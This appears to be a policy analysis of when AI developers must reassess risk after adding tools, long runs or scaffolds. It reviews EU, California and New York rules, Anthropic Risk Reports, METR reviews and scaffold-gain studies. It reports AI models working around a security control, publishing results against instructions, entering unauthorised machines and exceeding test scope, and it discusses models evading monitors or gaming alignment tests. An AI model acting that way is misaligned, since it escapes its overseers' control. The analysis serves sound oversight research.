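OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is partly a public summary of how the company follows the EU code. Its rules for updating a model report resemble the code's Measure 7.6, but its examples are narrower.

| | EU code | OpenAI's governance framework |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the model | Capabilities, propensities or affordances change materially, for example through more training, additional tools or more inference compute | Capabilities change materially through further post-training |
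| Change in use | Use or integrations change materially | Use or integrations into OpenAI's systems materially increase risk |
| Incidents | A serious incident or near miss, including one with a similar model | A serious incident |
| Timing of a deliberate change | Full assessment and updated report before release | Updated report "as appropriate" after a risk assessment |
| Lighter tests | Carried out continuously, at trigger points the developer has justified | May take place "from time to time", for example when OpenAI updates a model |

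OpenAI does not mention access to tools in its examples, though the assistant's terminal might still qualify as an integration. Under the EU code, the company asks whether the integrations have changed materially, which it can answer by looking at the product, whereas OpenAI's version has it ask whether the integration materially increases risk. It can hardly answer that without doing some of the assessment first.

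The June release fits OpenAI's examples even less well, since it involves neither further training nor a new integration. The company would have to describe it as a change in use. The EU text could cover it in more ways, through affordances and inference compute.

Despite the omission, OpenAI may still review a terminal before launching it. The items are only examples, and a public summary cannot reduce what the company committed to when it signed the code. OpenAI also commits to recording the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk may no longer hold, as the code requires, and its Preparedness Framework covers significant new features. But no sentence in the governance framework requires a new assessment when a model gets new tools, and the update rules apply only to models subject to the EU's AI Act.

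### "Substantially modified" models in California and New York

SB 53, which came into force on 1 January 2026, applies to frontier developers, meaning those who have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report must include facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Developers with annual revenues above $500 million have extra duties, including summarising in the report their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators.

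This duty requires developers to publish information, but not to run any particular test. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in its analysis *SB 53* (2025) that the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures. A large developer summarises whatever assessments its own framework requires, and it may publish the summary on the day of the launch. Even if SB 53 covered the assistant's new tools, the company might therefore have to publish only a new system card.

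It is unclear whether the law covers them, because it does not define "substantially modified." The rest of the text supports two readings.

On the narrow reading, a developer modifies a model only by changing its weights. The law defines a frontier model by the computation used in training, and in that context it refers to "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". Its definition of "deploy" also lists modification separately from "combination with other software". A lawyer for the company could argue that a terminal is other software, so attaching one combines it with the model without modifying the model. Neither the April nor the June release would then require a report.

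The broad reading relies on other definitions. The law describes an AI model as a "system that varies in its level of autonomy", and the catastrophes it is meant to prevent include attacks that a model carries out without meaningful oversight. It would be odd if a developer could remove nearly all oversight from a model without owing the public a new report. On this reading, both releases could qualify if they were large enough.

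The narrow reading is closer to the law's wording, but the broad one fits its purpose better. For now, developers choose which to follow. A large developer must explain in its published framework how it decides when a model is "substantially modified enough" to require a new report. Smaller frontier developers must also produce the basic report, but they don't have to publish a framework, so they don't have to explain their reading.

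An official definition does not seem to be coming soon. The California Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only to the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Earlier drafts would have let the Attorney General make rules on definitions of that kind, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, but the final version dropped this power. In July 2026, the National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026) summarised the duties then in force and repeated the phrase without mentioning a definition or guidance.

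Developers have not clarified "substantially modified" much either. OpenAI's governance framework, which is also its framework for SB 53, does not use the phrase. The nearest equivalents are its rules for updating model reports, which apply only to models under EU law, and its lighter tests for models whose risk profile may have changed. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and has proposed a similar federal law, under which developers would update system cards "if models are substantially modified". Its summary of the proposal doesn't define the phrase.

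The law is also somewhat unclear about whose modifications count. Before it passed, Out of Control's *More on SB 53*, a critical newsletter article, asked whether a developer would have to issue a new report if an unrelated company altered its model. The article proposed a sentence to rule this out, but the enacted section on transparency reports contains no such sentence. However, a frontier developer must report when it deploys the modified version itself, so the original developer can probably ignore changes made by others. A business that only adds tools to a purchased model has not trained one, so it is not a frontier developer. Since most agents run on models from a few large companies, many agents could be given access to a terminal without anyone having to issue a report under SB 53.

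Releases to a developer's own staff don't count as deployment, because the law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. If the company let its employees use the long-running assistant before releasing it to the public, it wouldn't need a transparency report for that stage. But as a large developer, it would still have to send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

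New York's RAISE Act now has nearly the same rules as California's law. The governor signed an amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the original act did not require transparency reports. The amendment copied that requirement from California, including the duty to describe how the developer decides when a model counts as substantially modified, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* shows. The chat assistant's releases would therefore raise the same doubts in both states.

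IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* describes a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services that can adopt rules to implement the act. This gives New York an advantage over California, because the office could state whether new tools or the loss of an approval step count as a substantial modification. In California, a binding definition would probably have to come from the legislature or the courts.

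### Does "material" leave the decision to the developer?

Critics of the weaker form can object that it lets the developer decide whether to review its own release. In April the company has a launch date, a finished product and perhaps a competitor with a similar one. If it decides that the terminal is not a material change, it launches on time and publishes nothing, so outsiders would not know that it had made a decision. The company may be honestly mistaken, because it has not tested the terminal.

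The objection is strongest for changes that come in small steps. Suppose the company lets the assistant read a user's mail, then draft replies, then send them, then read invoices, and finally pay them. Each change looks minor on its own, but by the end a stranger's email could lead the assistant to spend the user's money. A materiality rule can catch the combined change only if the company compares each version with the last one it fully assessed.

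The EU code and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework in effect count small changes together, because the test under each is whether the existing report or justification still holds. SB 53 refers to a modified version of "an existing frontier model" but does not specify which earlier version is the baseline. A developer that compared each version only with the previous one might never owe a new report.

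Companies also have less discretion than the objection suggests, at least in Europe. Measure 7.6 applies when the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification has failed, so the company can't rely on saying that it saw no problem. The code requires developers to keep a record of the key decisions in their risk assessments and show it to the AI Office on request. If the assistant caused a serious incident in July, the office could ask why the company had considered the June release immaterial. This check comes after the fact, but a company that expects it has a reason to prepare a good justification before the launch.

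A developer does not know whether a change is material until it has tested it, and lighter tests can help with this. If the developer runs a day of automated tests whenever an assistant gets a new tool, it has some evidence for deciding what to do next and can save the full assessment for cases where the scores change. The tests would need to cover the new configuration's failures as well as its skills, because a hacking benchmark would not detect that the assistant now deletes the wrong folders.

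The developer can best answer the objection by defining a material change before it has a particular release to defend. Under the EU code, the model report must list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the developer's justification would no longer hold, and the code gives the occurrence of one as an example of a ground for an update. In January, the company could write that its justification assumes three things: the assistant cannot run code, a person approves every purchase, message and deletion, and no run lasts longer than 30 minutes. The April release breaks the first assumption and the June release breaks the other two. People could then compare each release with the list instead of estimating how much a terminal adds or arguing about the word "material".

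A developer can still weaken this method by writing a short or vague list, though the AI Office receives the report and can see what the list leaves out. In California, a developer's account of "substantially modified" could serve the same purpose, since a large developer must comply with the framework it publishes and must publish any material change to it within 30 days, with reasons. But SB 53 sets no minimum for what the account must contain. A company could write "significant changes in capability", which would commit it to very little, instead of a clear rule such as "any tool that lets the model run code". The penalties are also small for companies of this size. The National Law Review gives the maximum as $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any developer that the law classes as large.

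Under the strong form, too, the developer decides how much testing each release needs, but it can't skip making that decision. A company could combine the two forms by recording a decision for every agentic release and doing a full review whenever a release breaks an assumption on its list. For the chat assistant, that would mean full reviews in April and June, and a one-line entry in the record when it gets a calculator.

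## The view that risk should be assessed continuously, not release by release

The risk from the chat assistant can change in May even if the company behind it holds full reviews in April and June. Users may connect it to accounts the company hadn't considered, outsiders may share better prompts for misusing it, and company staff may already be working with the assistant's successor. Supporters of continuous assessment want developers to catch such changes without waiting for the next release.

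### Why a launch can be the wrong time to assess risk

Developers usually use a new model themselves before they sell it, and they never sell some models. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an outside summary of Anthropic's August risk assessment, says that the company's most capable model on 15 July 2026 was Model 2, which it used only internally. A rule that applied only to public launches would not have covered that model.

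A misaligned model might also do the most damage inside the company that built it. Anthropic thinks near-term sabotage by a model is most plausible within major AI companies, where the model could influence how its successors are trained and tamper with evidence about their safety. If that happened during internal use, an assessment at launch would come too late to prevent it.

An assessment on a fixed date also captures the combined effect of small changes, such as weekly improvements to the assistant's scaffold.

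METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study, examined the risk from AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March, regardless of what the companies launched in those weeks. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes periodic assessment of a whole company as much more promising for misalignment than assessing one model at its public deployment. Launch is still a sensible time to assess the risk of misuse by customers, because they can't misuse a product until they have it.

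### OpenAI's long-running model

Some failures appear only when people give a model real work. OpenAI's main example is the long-running model that published its benchmark results on a public website against instructions. In a second incident OpenAI describes, the model tried to get other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. When a security control blocked it, the model worked around the control and openly explained that it was doing so. Each step could look acceptable by itself, which is a problem for safeguards that approve or block one action at a time.

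While access was paused, OpenAI based new tests on these failures. It also found that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs, and that training them to remember instructions kept them behaving as intended for longer. It added a monitor that can pause a run and alert the user, and made long runs easier for users to inspect.

Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model entered other machines assigned to its user and tried to enter machines belonging to other employees, without a good reason. A business customer might take that more seriously than OpenAI did.

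OpenAI then restored limited internal access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. This is encouraging, but the company gave no failure rates for either period. The replay also used situations like those that had led to the safeguards, so it is weak evidence about new kinds of failure.

### Would a better review have caught the failures?

OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. That is surely true, but these failures look possible to anticipate. The model published its results during an internal evaluation, so a long enough test did reveal the behaviour. OpenAI's existing safety tests had missed it, and the company now says tests should match the length of real runs. Testers could also have measured how well the model remembered its instructions after several hours.

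Rare failures are much harder to find in advance than common ones. If a failure occurs in a share p of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a common failure. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without its usual cyber safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, or 21%, the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. At that rate, testers would have about a 90% chance of seeing the problem in ten runs. If a failure occurs in one run in 1,000, they need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance. At ten hours per run, that is 30,000 hours of running time, and a person or a program also has to recognise the failure in the records.

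Developers can make their tests more like real use. *The perilous state of frontier AI* (2026) cites a June 2026 OpenAI study that used about 1.3 million conversations to simulate deployment before release. The simulation's predictions were off by a median factor of 1.5, and the method worked only for behaviours that occurred at least about once in 200,000 messages. A behaviour at that threshold would occur five times a day in a product that handles a million messages daily. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) treats simulation as one method among several, alongside fixed tests, monitoring during training and internal use, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour.

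A better review would probably have caught the failures OpenAI saw. They came up during limited use by some of its staff, which suggests that they weren't extremely rare, although OpenAI doesn't say how many runs there were. The case also supports the view that longer runs need their own review, since OpenAI's old tests were poorly suited to them. It supports continuous assessment mainly because OpenAI had limited and monitored the model's use, and so could stop when its tests turned out to be inadequate.

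### Opening access in steps

Staged deployment builds on that advantage. In June, the company could let a small share of users run the chat assistant for hours without approval, then wait a month before adding more, instead of including everyone at once. The table uses the earlier invented figures, in which the assistant without an approval step causes 100 damaging actions in a million tasks.

| Share of users with long runs | Tasks in a month | Expected damaging actions | Chance of seeing none |
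|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 10% | 100,000 | 10 | Less than 0.01% |
| 100% | 1,000,000 | 100 | Practically zero |

The company would learn little from a month without incidents among 1% of users, because even an assistant as unreliable as the one in the example would have a better than one-in-three chance of such a month. With 10% of users, it would almost certainly see the problem, but about ten actions would do damage first, which is still far fewer than 100. The company would have to decide in advance how many incidents should stop the expansion, or it might explain each one away.

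Staging works much less well for catastrophic misuse. A company can tolerate a few deleted folders while it learns that its assistant is unreliable, but it can't wait for the first successful attack on a hospital. Early users may also be unrepresentative. Employees who try out the assistant are unlikely to attack anyone with it, so a month without incidents inside the company is weak evidence of how criminals would use it. Evaluating capabilities and safeguards before the launch is better suited to those risks.

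Staged deployment doesn't remove the release decision either. OpenAI decided to give some staff access, then withdraw it, then restore it after more testing. The chat assistant's company would face a similar decision before each increase in users. It would have more evidence each time, but someone would still have to review it before the next group got access.

### When monitoring finds the problem too late

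Harm can occur before anyone detects it, and it may be impossible to undo. OpenAI quickly withdrew the results its model had published, but other participants in the benchmark had already seen them. Six later record-breaking entries cited the withdrawn post, including one from an Anthropic model. Nobody seems to have been harmed, but withdrawing the post would have been just as ineffective if the model had published a customer's medical records.

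Detection can also take months. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that a search of about 141,000 transcripts had found three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth, which took place in January. Anthropic already had the transcript, but its first search missed it, and the company found the incident only in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar or worse severity.

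A monitor that can pause a run, like OpenAI's, is a partial answer to this objection, since it can act before the run ends. But it has to detect the problem quickly, and a single deletion or payment may take less than a second. For actions like these, the assistant needs a block or an approval step that takes effect before the action.

The objection also applies to release reviews, because all four of Anthropic's incidents happened during tests. The models were supposed to work in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. More testing before each agentic release would create more opportunities for such accidents unless developers also isolated their tests better.

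Another objection is that monitoring does not repair the model. A monitor may stop the assistant from deleting the wrong folder, but the assistant can try again later. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to two tendencies in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had already described both tendencies in earlier system cards, but the incidents still happened.

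OpenAI responded by retraining its model as well as monitoring it. This is clearly better than monitoring alone, but retraining can hide a problem instead of fixing it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the alignment tests that companies report. Similarly, if a developer trained a model until its monitor stopped raising alarms, the model could simply have learned to evade the monitor. Keeping some tests and monitors out of training would give the developer a fairer check of whether retraining had fixed the problem.

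### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Monitoring also does not settle how much risk remains across all of a developer's models, or whether that risk is worth taking. Anthropic addresses these questions in Risk Reports, which it introduced in February 2026 with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. That version dropped the 4x and six-month rule.

Anthropic (2026) did not mention the 4x rule when it explained the rewrite, but it described problems with the assessments the rule triggered. Knowing exactly when to test is not much help if the results are inconclusive, and Anthropic had found it much harder than expected to tell whether a model had passed a capability threshold. Its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't establish that the risk was high. It had supported a large laboratory trial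 to learn more, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report describes the position on a coverage date up to 30 days before publication. It covers every model publicly deployed on that date, plus any internal model that Anthropic thinks could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those in earlier reports. The company has to explain how each model's abilities, behaviour and safeguards fit together, and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. These reports supplement the system cards it publishes with new models.

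Anthropic must publish an extra analysis between reports in two situations. The first is when it publicly deploys a model that it considers "significantly more capable" than any model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. The policy gives no number for "significantly", so Anthropic has replaced a measurable trigger with its own judgement. The second is when it determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed. It then has 30 days to publish, but the policy sets no deadline for making the determination.

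A Risk Report always covers an internal model if Anthropic is using it for large-scale, fully autonomous research. This condition depends on how the model is used, so giving an old model more autonomy could bring it into the report even if its weights had not changed. The policy has no similar condition for products like the chat assistant.

If the assistant's company followed these rules, it might publish reports in March and September, with coverage dates in February and August. The September report would be the first to include the April tools and the June long runs, five and three months after users got them. If the company reported every three months, the tools could appear in June, but the long runs would probably still have to wait until September. Neither release would clearly require an extra analysis, because the policy compares models and the assistant's model stays the same.

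Once a Risk Report describes a safeguard, Anthropic must either keep its practice in line with the description or track and report noteworthy changes. It should also try hard to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk. If the March report relied on users approving each consequential action, the company would have to consider the risk before dropping that step in June, but it could wait until September to tell the public.

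Shorter intervals would reduce these delays, but Anthropic has had trouble with them. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval between its comprehensive assessments from three months to six, because teams had been running frequent tests at the expense of thorough ones. Anthropic (2026) also reports that it finished one round three days late to improve the elicitation. But at the recent rate of progress, the length of software task AI can complete would nearly triple between two reports six months apart. *The perilous state of frontier AI* cites METR's estimate that this length has doubled about every four months since 2024.

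Critics worry more about what happens when a report finds a high risk. Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Under version 3.4, Anthropic promises delays only in circumstances that depend on competitors, such as when it has a significant lead. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that the company has abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the change as necessary for flexibility.

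After reading a Risk Report, the company's leaders can halt a deployment, but they can also publish a candid account of a serious risk and continue the deployment. A review before a release at least forces them to decide whether to proceed before users get the product.

### METR's reviews of the Risk Reports

Anthropic writes its own Risk Reports, and its policy requires outside review only in limited circumstances, but the company has invited METR to review parts of them. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* assessed the first report, from February 2026, and found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

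In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the August report for METR. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of 15 July. The reviewers' best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

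Weak monitoring is a serious problem for Anthropic's argument. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the argument's central claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, the ability to deliberately undermine oversight without being noticed. That claim lets the company treat the lack of observed sabotage as evidence that the models aren't attempting any.

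The strength of that evidence depends on the monitors. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that a model is secretly attempting sabotage. If the monitors would catch such a model 90% of the time and never raise false alarms, a period without alarms reduces the chance to about 1%. If they would catch it only 30% of the time, the chance is still about 7%. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges part of the difficulty, listing among its limitations that models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes, and that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

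A defender of Risk Reports can point out that METR agreed with the overall conclusion and that its review was fairly light. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

METR had much more access for its next review. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. When the review was published, the coverage date was 16 weeks in the past and Anthropic had released a newer model, Opus 5. A review that slow can improve the next report but is too late to help anyone decide whether to launch an assistant next week.

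More access did not make all the evidence public. On the same day, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which was not tied to any release. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Outsiders can read METR's conclusions but have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

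Even so, Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he was sceptical of periodic reports at first but came to think they revealed much that Anthropic did not have to disclose. He discusses one instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. A review held only at launches could easily miss such a lapse, since staff can give an agent too much access at any time.

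## How much capability tools and scaffolds add to the same model

The case for testing a model only once depends on later tools adding less capability than the original test allowed for. Researchers can check this by running the same weights on the same tasks with different scaffolds, tools or computing budgets. Their results range from no gain to nearly double the score. Much of this variation comes from the starting set-up, since a good scaffold adds much less to a model that is already well equipped.

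### Measuring the gain with the weights held fixed

The simplest way to measure what a new set-up adds is to compare the same model's scores with the old one and the new one. If the chat assistant's model solves 40% of a set of hacking tasks in January's set-up and 47% in April's, the new set-up added 7 points. The cause of the gain is harder to identify because scaffolds differ in many ways at once. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a comparison of the source code of coding agents, lists one that gives its model no tools and another that provides 35. Some agents give the model the whole history of a run, while others condense it. A clean comparison changes only one of these features.

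Points also mean different things on different tests. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted them into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training computation to get the same improvement without the new tool or scaffold. The calculation has four steps:

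1. Measure the score p of a model whose training used computation C, without the tool.
2. Measure the score p* of a model whose training used the same C, with the tool.
3. Estimate C′, the training computation that would bring a model without the tool up to p*.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Suppose each tenfold increase in training computation adds 10 points on the hacking tasks. The terminal added 7 points, so C′/C is 10 to the power 7/10, or about 5. Anthropic's old 4x rule would have missed this fivefold gain. If a tenfold increase added only 2 points, the same 7 points would be worth 10 to the power 7/2, or about 3,000x, even though the terminal would be no more useful. Davidson and colleagues warn that a very high figure may only mean that extra training hardly helps on that test.

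They drew their own figures from other researchers' papers. Toolformer, a small model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, gained more than 20x on questions about facts, arithmetic and dates, but nothing on translation. WebGPT, which used a web browser, gained about 13x on answering questions. Both needed a little fine-tuning, so their weights changed slightly. LATS, a scaffold that searches through many alternative attempts, did not change the weights. With it, GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 with basic prompting on short programming problems, a gain of more than 10x, but it used about 80 times as much computing on each problem.

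These numbers are now mainly of historical interest. Researchers who invent a technique tend to report the tests on which it does well, and most of the comparisons were with a model that had no tools. The unit also does not work for agents. A model without a terminal cannot carry out any step of a network attack by itself, however long its developer trains it, so the ratio C′/C is undefined.

Later studies mostly compare one agent set-up with another, which is more relevant to the dispute over reviews than comparing a model with and without tools. Nobody doubts that giving a model a terminal helps it. A developer who wants to rely on January's test needs to know how much a product's scaffold adds to a model that the testers had already equipped with tools.

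### Why Claude Code added nothing in one study and 36 points in another

In February, METR (2026) compared Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold for programming work, with ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. Both scaffolds ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. METR measured the model's time horizon with each scaffold, which is the length of task (in human working time) at which it succeeds half the time. It then resampled the results many times to see how often each scaffold came out ahead. Claude Code did so in 50.7% of the samples. With GPT-5, OpenAI's Codex scaffold beat METR's own scaffold in 14.5% of samples. Neither difference was statistically significant.

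The team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public ranking of AI agents, also tested the same model and scaffold and got a very different result. Its CORE-Bench test asks an agent to reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that Opus 4.5 scored 42% in the team's standard scaffold, CORE-Agent, and 78% in Claude Code. The team later raised the second score to 95% by correcting its grading, but that part of the increase did not come from the scaffold.

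The obvious explanations for a null result like METR's are that the old scaffold already drew out nearly all of the model's capability or that the new scaffold was poor.

METR checked whether its tests were hiding a gain from the new scaffolds. Its researcher read transcripts of tasks on which the new scaffolds had done much worse than the old ones, and gave credit for answers that the scoring program had rejected because of stray spaces or line breaks. Quadrupling the budget for Opus 4.5 barely changed the result. Even so, GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help when there was no user to respond, and Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes made its limited queries through a script without printing the answers. People mostly use both products interactively, and METR's tasks had no person to consult, so this mismatch may have hidden some gain.

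I still expect the first explanation to account for most of it, if only because Claude Code can clearly get a lot out of Opus 4.5.

A model with a bad scaffold would be unlikely to score 78% on CORE-Bench. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different tasks, but it suggests that ReAct was a strong starting point and CORE-Agent a weak one.

The leaderboard team's results for other Anthropic models support this.

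| Model | Score in CORE-Agent | Score in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Opus 4.1 | 51% | Almost 10 points lower |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

Opus 4.5 is a better model than the older Opus 4.1, but it did worse in CORE-Agent. The team suggests that Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which helped weaker models, may hinder stronger ones. In either case, CORE-Agent was a poor test of Opus 4.5, though it had been adequate for Opus 4.1.

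METR's result supports testing a model once, since a simple, general loop brought out as much capability as a polished product did. But a developer who had relied on CORE-Agent would have measured about half the capability that customers could get from a product already on sale.

### Other scaffold comparisons

Small updates to a scaffold may add very little capability. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, an open-source coding scaffold, with one fixed model on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. The share of bugs fixed showed no statistically significant improvement, while later releases used nearly twice as many tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes). Each task counted for 2 percentage points, so the study could easily have missed a small difference between two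 releases, but a large, steady gain across all 35 would have been visible.

The second explanation is better supported here. Changes to how the scaffold manages the model's context often coincided with worse results, and every loss of quality that the researchers documented had passed the project's automatic checks. But releases with many new features tended to fix more bugs, so other changes probably cancelled out some real gains and left the trend flat. The five scaffolds the researchers studied averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week, and a full capability evaluation of each release would mostly have measured noise.

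Larger design changes can matter much more. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The scaffolds were ReAct, one that divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, and one that made the model write a plan before it could use any tools. Starace registered the predictions in advance and completed 5,907 runs.

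On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in ReAct and 84% in the scaffold with three roles. This 28-point gap excludes runs affected by a software fault, and counting them as failures reduces it to 14 points. GPT-5.5's scores varied by only about 6 points. ReAct also had a web browser where the other two set-ups had a search tool, so the tools may account for part of the gap. Tools can't explain all the differences in the study, because Claude Haiku 4.5 did clearly worse on the easier questions when it had to plan first than in the three-role scaffold, which had the same tools.

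No scaffold was best for every model, and Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found the same in the leaderboard's data on 18 models. On GAIA, switching from a general scaffold to a specialised one helped some models and harmed others. Across the benchmarks, the choice of scaffold explained more of the variation in performance at a given price than the choice of model did, though most of the specialised scaffolds were built for the benchmark they were tested on. In extreme cases, changing the scaffold made the same accuracy about 100 times cheaper.

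A cheaper attack lets more people reach a model's highest level of capability but does not raise that level, so it would not overturn a capability finding. Testers who want their result to last should try several scaffolds on each new model and keep the best score, because the scaffold that did best last year may fall behind with this year's models, as CORE-Agent did.

### Longer runs and larger budgets

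When the chat assistant starts to run for hours in June, it can use far more tokens on each task, though it gets no new tool. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measures how much capability extra tokens add. In their main experiment, the researchers, most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI in one ReAct-style scaffold, with ten attempts at each task. They raised the token budget well above the usual level.

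| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Budget in the study | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (work in a terminal) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
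| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The three small gains have different causes. On the two software benchmarks, evaluators already allow long runs, so allowing even longer ones added little. But AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising a lower limit, from 1 million to 10 million tokens, improved performance on those benchmarks by about 25%. On HealthBench, the starting budget was tiny, yet making it more than 600 times as large barely improved performance. Medical advice of this kind seems to need little more than the model's first few attempts.

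Some coding tasks don't need an agent. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) describes a test in which a 32-billion-parameter model had to write a missing piece of a program. The model did better when it was given the file than when it had ten steps in an agent scaffold to find and edit it. With the scaffold, it needed 75 steps to do as well.

Hacking is at the other extreme. AISI estimates that with 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models can reliably complete cyber tasks that take a person about 2 hours. With 50 million, they can complete tasks that take a person about 14 hours. AISI had earlier estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months as new models come out. A sevenfold increase is about 2.8 doublings, so the gain from the larger budget equals roughly 13 months of progress in models. Using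 the 131-day doubling time that METR (2026) estimated for software tasks, it equals about a year.

In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI gave seven models up to 100 million tokens to attempt each of two simulated attacks. One was a 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours, and the other was a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Increasing the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% and required no special skill from the person running the model. No model finished the company network attack with less than 30 million tokens. The models did poorly on the industrial system, where even the most recent ones averaged fewer than two steps.

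Extra tokens probably help so much in hacking because an agent can see whether an exploit worked and try again if it didn't. McFadyen and colleagues saw a similar effect on Humanity's Last Exam, where the larger budget added 15.5 points if the testers told the model whether each answer was right and 8.3 if they didn't. Ordinary users with a hard question can't provide that feedback, but a hacking agent gets it automatically from the target computer.

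This is the strongest evidence against relying on one test, because a short test can put a model on the wrong side of a threshold. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If a developer had set its threshold at 20%, the model would have scored well below it on the shorter test. An ordinary attacker could afford the larger budget, since AISI's runs of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average.

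Testers sometimes keep token budgets low on purpose. AISI explained in May 2026 that without its limit of 2.5 million tokens, models would succeed so often that it could no longer calculate their time horizons. The limit makes models easy to compare, but the results understate what the models can do.

### Do the gains shrink as models improve?

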